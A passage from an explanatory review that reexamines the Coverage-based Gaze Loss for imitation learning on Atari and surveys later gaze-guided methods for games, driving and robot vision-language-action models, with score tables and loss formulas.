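CGL's scores match exactly in Alien, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and almost exactly in Freeway. The agent was probably pressing one key nearly all the time in these games, but confirming this would take a log of its actions, not just the scores.

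In the other four games, the comparison is inconclusive. Bellemare and colleagues list only the best action, so a score of 2,770 in Name This Game might come from another action. Their agent also acted once every five frames and stopped after 18,000 frames, and other settings would change the scores. A constant score doesn't always mean that the agent repeated one action. The game software is deterministic, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will play the same game again if it starts from the same state.

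Still, the 250% gain in Ms. Pac-Man doesn't look like an agent learning to follow ghosts. Plain BCO scored 60 points every time and BCO with CGL scored 210 every time, so the gaze loss may only have changed which key the agent was stuck on. Even in Centipede, where the method had a big success, the agent's 8,391 points were about half of the 16,527 that Bellemare and colleagues got by repeating a single action.

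The BC scores don't have this problem. They vary between episodes in almost every game, and in Freeway they are around 30, well above the score from repeating a single action.

### The printed-action test

Saran and colleagues also tested whether CGL reduces causal confusion. In all 20 games, they printed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done in three Atari games. They then trained BC with and without CGL on 15 minutes of play. The demonstrators never saw the printed text, so their gaze should steer the network away from it.

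On average, scores fell by 47.8% without CGL and by 34.0% with it. The difference was clearest in H.E.R.O., where plain BC fell from 13,255 points to 110, while BC with CGL fell from 19,023 to 10,038. In Berzerk, BC lost about two thirds of its score, and BC with CGL lost an eighth.

The results for the other games are mixed. CGL lost proportionally more than BC in eight of the 20 games, including Bank Heist and River Raid. CGL's average also benefits from Enduro, where its score rose from 4.2 to 8.3 points after the misleading text appeared. That counts as a 98% gain, though both scores are close to zero. Without Enduro, the average drop is 46.6% for BC and 40.9% for CGL, so the gap shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 6.

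Saran and colleagues also report that, with the text on the screen, CGL beat BC by 571% on average. Nearly all of this comes from H.E.R.O., where BC scored 110 points and CGL scored 10,038, which counts as a 9,051% improvement. Without that game the average is 100%, and the median over the games with a usable baseline is 49%. With no text on the screen, the median was already 47%, so in a typical game the false cue hardly changed CGL's lead over BC. Saran and colleagues left the 571% figure out of the conference version of the paper.

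### Where the trained networks look

If CGL works as intended, networks trained with it should respond more to what players watch. Saran and colleagues first compared activation maps on a Breakout screen from two BCO networks, one trained with CGL and one without. Only the network trained with CGL responded in the area of human gaze. As they acknowledge, this only confirms that the layer they trained to match gaze does match it.

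For their second check, Saran and colleagues made attention maps of the whole network, using the same blurring method they had used on the reinforcement learning agents. In Breakout, T-REX's reward network depended on the ball only when they trained it with CGL. This fits the large rise in the Breakout score.

The paper also includes a failure from Ms. Pac-Man, on a screen where the human gaze map has two separate peaks and the network trained with CGL didn't attend to both. With 30 minutes of play, CGL lowered the T-REX score in this game from 967 to 577. The two examples suggest that attention closer to human gaze is associated with higher scores, but they cover only two screens, and the paper doesn't measure the trained imitation learners' attention across all the games.

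### The limits its authors name

Saran and colleagues list the need for extensive tuning as a limitation only in the longer version of the paper. Training has to minimize two losses at once, and the right balance between them is hard to find. For some networks, the best available trade-offs may form a concave Pareto front. Changing $\alpha$ then makes training jump from one extreme to the other, and no value gives a balance in between. They suggest trying an older optimization method by Platt and Barr, which adjusts the balance during training.

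The other limitation is that CGL treats each game state separately, with its own gaze map, although a player may look at something now and act on it a moment later. AGIL and GMD have the same limitation, and Saran and colleagues leave the use of gaze over time to future work.

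## Did the gains hold up, and how is gaze used now?

CGL's gains nearly vanished in a 2025 comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who tested it on 15 Atari games alongside their own gaze method, GABRIL. CGL improved on plain BC by a mean of 1.4% and a median of 0.1%. For this comparison they recorded 1,160 minutes of new play with eye tracking. They trained eight networks per method on each game, from different random seeds, and evaluated each network with 100 seeds. Luck in a single training run therefore affects these averages much less than it could affect the 2021 scores.

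They also repeated the test with the previous action shown on the screen, where gaze ought to be most useful. CGL's mean gain there was 0.8%, and its median gain was −1.3%.

Each of these small average gains depends on one game. CGL raised the Road Runner score by 19%, and its average gain over the other 14 games was about 0.2%. When the previous action was shown on the screen, CGL raised the Q*bert score by 38% but lowered scores in the other games by an average of 1.8%.

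The ranking of the methods changed too. In 2021, CGL had higher average gains than AGIL and GMD, but here both beat it. The table below also includes two gaze methods described later in this section (GRIL and a contrastive loss) and OREO, which uses no gaze. OREO finds objects in the image and randomly hides whole objects from the network during training.

| Method | Needs gaze to play? | Mean gain over BC | Mean gain with previous action shown |
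|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | No | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| CGL | No | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | Yes | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| GRIL | No | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | Yes | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | No | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | No | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Yes | 22.7% | 32.7% |

### Why the two comparisons might disagree

The amount of data probably isn't the reason. The new recordings average 77 minutes per game, which is between the 15 and 300 minutes that Saran and colleagues used, and CGL had large gains with both amounts. The choice of games doesn't explain much either. Eleven of the 15 games are also in Atari-HEAD, and CGL's mean gain on those was only 1.8%.

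The recordings differ more. Atari-HEAD paused the game at every frame, but the new players played live at 10 to 20 frames a second, so what they looked at on a given frame may have mattered for an action several frames later. This could hurt CGL, which uses one gaze map per state. The new games also had "sticky" actions. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose, so an agent couldn't do well by reproducing a fixed sequence.

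The quality of play is another possible reason. BC did poorly on Atari-HEAD in preliminary experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, possibly because its players weren't good enough, so they collected their own data and discarded weak episodes. Low baselines may have inflated the 2021 percentages, but the new baseline also left room for improvement, since plain BC averaged only 6.8 points in Breakout.

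They were also testing a rival to CGL, so they had less reason to tune CGL well. They searched for good settings for every method, but they don't list the gaze weights they tried for CGL or say which gaze maps it received. AGIL and GMD also had the advantage of using gaze while playing.

The result shows that the 2021 gains don't carry over reliably to new players and game settings, and it rests on far more training runs than those gains did. CGL may still have helped on Atari-HEAD.

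*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CGL without testing it, but its results show that gaze methods can perform inconsistently on Atari-HEAD itself. Using one player's recordings, AGIL scored lower than BC in Asterix (228 points against 306) and Freeway, but higher in Seaquest. The paper's own method applies hand-written logical rules to the objects on the screen, and gives less weight to facts about objects that a gaze network predicts the player would ignore. With the same rules, adding gaze raised the Asterix score from 2,519 to 6,308.

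### How GABRIL uses gaze

GABRIL resembles CGL in where it applies gaze, but uses a different gaze map and loss. Its map, or mask, includes earlier and later fixations, with a fixation's weight multiplied by 0.7 for each frame it is away from the current one. Later fixations are available because training happens after the recording, and they help because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important.

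The loss is a squared error, added to the ordinary BC loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{x}\bigl(\phi(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's activation map, $g$ is the gaze mask, $M$ is the number of pixels and $\lambda$ sets the weight of gaze. The mask's highest value is 1, whereas a CGL heatmap sums to 1.

In the four-cell example used earlier for CGL, the gaze rescaled to a peak of 1 is $(1, 0.43, 0, 0)$. Under GABRIL's loss, the map that misses the main fixation, $(0.01, 0.49, 0.25, 0.25)$, has an average squared error of 0.28. The map with 90% of its activation on unwatched cells, $(0.07, 0.03, 0.45, 0.45)$, has an error of 0.36. CGL's losses for the same two maps are 2.83 and 2.30, which reverses the ranking. GABRIL's loss therefore penalizes activation outside the gaze more, relative to a missed fixation, than CGL's does.

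Banayeeanzade and colleagues support their approach with a short proof. If gaze doesn't depend on misleading features, and a network's internal features contain only what its gaze prediction contains, then its actions can't depend on misleading features either. They acknowledge that neither condition holds fully in practice, because people get distracted and a network that kept only gaze information would often lack what it needs to choose a good action.

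GABRIL improved on BC in 12 of the 15 normal games, and in 14 of the misleading versions, which show the previous action on the screen. OREO matched GABRIL's 13.0% mean gain in the normal games without any gaze data, so the evidence for gaze is much stronger in the misleading versions, where GABRIL gained 27.1% and OREO 11.3%. In CARLA, a driving simulator, GABRIL beat BC by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The "179%" in the paper's abstract is GABRIL's improvement relative to those of other methods, not a gain in game score.

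### Predicting gaze, blurring images and doing without an eye tracker

In *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, Thakur and colleagues (2023) trained GRIL to fly a simulated quadrotor to a target vehicle. GRIL uses one network to predict both the action and the gaze position, so its shared layers have to represent whatever helps predict where people look. Unlike CGL, GRIL doesn't directly reduce activation elsewhere. This may partly explain why GRIL did better than CGL on Atari, though the 2025 comparison didn't isolate the cause.

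Scott Niekum, who co-wrote the CGL paper, later worked on a method that acts on the network's output. *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) makes two altered copies of each driving image, one with the regions people looked at blurred and the other with everything else blurred. A contrastive loss trains the network so that blurring the watched regions changes its output more than blurring the rest. This addresses a weakness of CGL, whose map can match gaze while later layers rely on other features.

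They collected about 70 minutes of usable driving in virtual reality. Further training on a mixture of human and computer-generated driving gave a driving score of 7.81 out of 100, and adding the gaze loss raised it to 9.61. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests, the contrastive loss barely helped on Atari but came second to GABRIL in CARLA, so a weak Atari result doesn't rule out a benefit in driving.

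In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) replaced the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. They give it frames from a demonstration and ask for a summary of the task and a list of objects. A separate detector tracks those objects, and the vision-language model then selects the ones relevant to the demonstrator's action. For example, it should select a pedestrian on the road but usually not one on the pavement.

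The selected objects become peaks in a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that matter. The loss penalizes activation outside these peaks but doesn't require any inside them. Saran and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite from CGL. The method still raised the driving score in CARLA from 47.8 to 62.4 on familiar routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones.

AutoFocus-IL scored about two points above the best method that used human gaze, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of its own score, so it's safer to conclude that it matched human gaze in this test. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, against 8 of 40 for BC, but Gong and colleagues had no human gaze data for that comparison. They also found that including objects' earlier positions raised the average driving score from 28.3 to 41.0, which suggests that GABRIL's use of several frames may account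 for some of its advantage over CGL.

### Attention in reinforcement learning

Human attention can also help agents that learn from rewards. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) asked people to click on the important parts of a few images, then trained a network to predict the important parts of the rest. A click records what a person thinks is relevant, which may include things they would never need to look at directly while acting.

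They tested several ways of using the maps on four simulated robot tasks. A standard convolutional network succeeded 46% of the time. Adding the saliency map as an extra image channel raised this to 58%, but using it to mask the image lowered it to 36%, which supports the argument for keeping the rest of the image available. With a transformer instead, success rose from 48% to 57% when saliency was used only while training the image encoder, and to 65% when the agent also received it while acting. In the 2025 Atari comparison, however, the extra-channel method had an average score 11.8% below BC's.

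*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to learn where to focus from its returns, the total rewards it collects, instead of from human attention. If the network represents two situations similarly but they lead to different returns, the details that distinguish them are probably important. The method stores image features with their returns, finds similar features with higher and lower returns, and trains an attention module to tell them apart. The module has only five parameters, which set the position and shape of one oval region.

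On one task, this agent reached 50% success with 2.52 times fewer training steps than the standard agent. But the method needs returns that vary, so it learns little when almost every attempt fails and gets the same reward, a problem human gaze doesn't have. The single region also works poorly for tasks such as two-handed manipulation, where the robot must attend to separate places at once.

### From Atari networks to robot models

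Researchers now apply the same idea to vision-language-action (VLA) models, large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Some systems use gaze while the robot is working, such as *Gaze2Act* (2026), in which the operator of a humanoid robot wears gaze-tracking glasses. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) cites CGL and, like it, uses gaze only in training.

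A VLA model divides each image into patches, and its attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to later calculations. Pani and Yang take the attention that the written instruction gives to each patch, $S$, and compare it with the share of gaze on that patch, $G$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, S).$$

The divergence has the same direction as in CGL, and the part of the model that produces actions can still use every patch.

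Existing robot datasets rarely include gaze, so Pani and Yang used a network that predicts it from video. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot picks up an object from different locations, success rose from 85.9% to 95.5%. More than half of this gain came from one of the ten locations, next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success did not change at four locations and fell at two. On three real-robot tasks, the gains were 8 to 12 percentage points after full training.

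### Does recorded gaze beat a substitute?

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses recordings of real gaze. Twenty people remotely controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker, and produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Each person saw one camera view at a time, but the model receives several, so the system uses depth measurements and matching image details to work out where the point the person looked at appears in the other views.

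On 18 real tasks, with 100 attempts per task and method, the gaze loss raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6%. It helped on every task, by 3 to 25 points. Half the attempts involved changes such as moved objects or new distractors, and success on those rose from 40.3% to 50.3%. The confidence intervals for the overall averages don't overlap, but they reflect variation between attempts, not between training runs.

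The most useful experiment replaced recorded gaze with other targets on six of the tasks.

| Target for the model's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| No gaze loss | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Saliency predicted by a network | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The Atari experiments left open whether almost any extra loss would have helped. It didn't in this robot experiment, where the central and uniform targets both made performance worse. Predicted saliency provided 7.7 of the 14 points gained with recorded gaze, so more than half of the benefit was available without an eye tracker. Recorded gaze was best on all six tasks, but its average lead of 6.3 points over predicted saliency is small enough that the experiment would be worth repeating with several training runs.

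The central target also matters for the main result, because the system falls back on it when it can't transfer gaze to another camera. In a check on five tasks, transfer worked for 71.0% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79.4% in the left, so better transfer might increase the gain.

Pani and colleagues also tested recorded gaze on LIBERO-Spatial, and success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. Both figures are below the 85.9% that Pani and Yang reported without gaze. The setups evidently differ too much to tell from these two papers whether recorded gaze is better than predicted gaze on that benchmark.

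The gains depend heavily on the weight of the gaze loss, $\lambda$. On the six real tasks, average success was 73.5% with $\lambda = 0.001$, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. A weight of 0.01 was slightly worse than no gaze loss. Pani and Yang found the same pattern in simulation, with 90.8%, 82.2% and 41.6% at low, moderate and high weights, against 82.0% without gaze. In both papers, the weight was chosen on the same tasks used to report success, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

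A weight that works well in one setting may be useless in another. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a weight of 10 for GABRIL on Atari and 0.0001 in the driving simulator. If CGL is equally sensitive to its weight, a search that missed the right range could have contributed to its 1.4% result.
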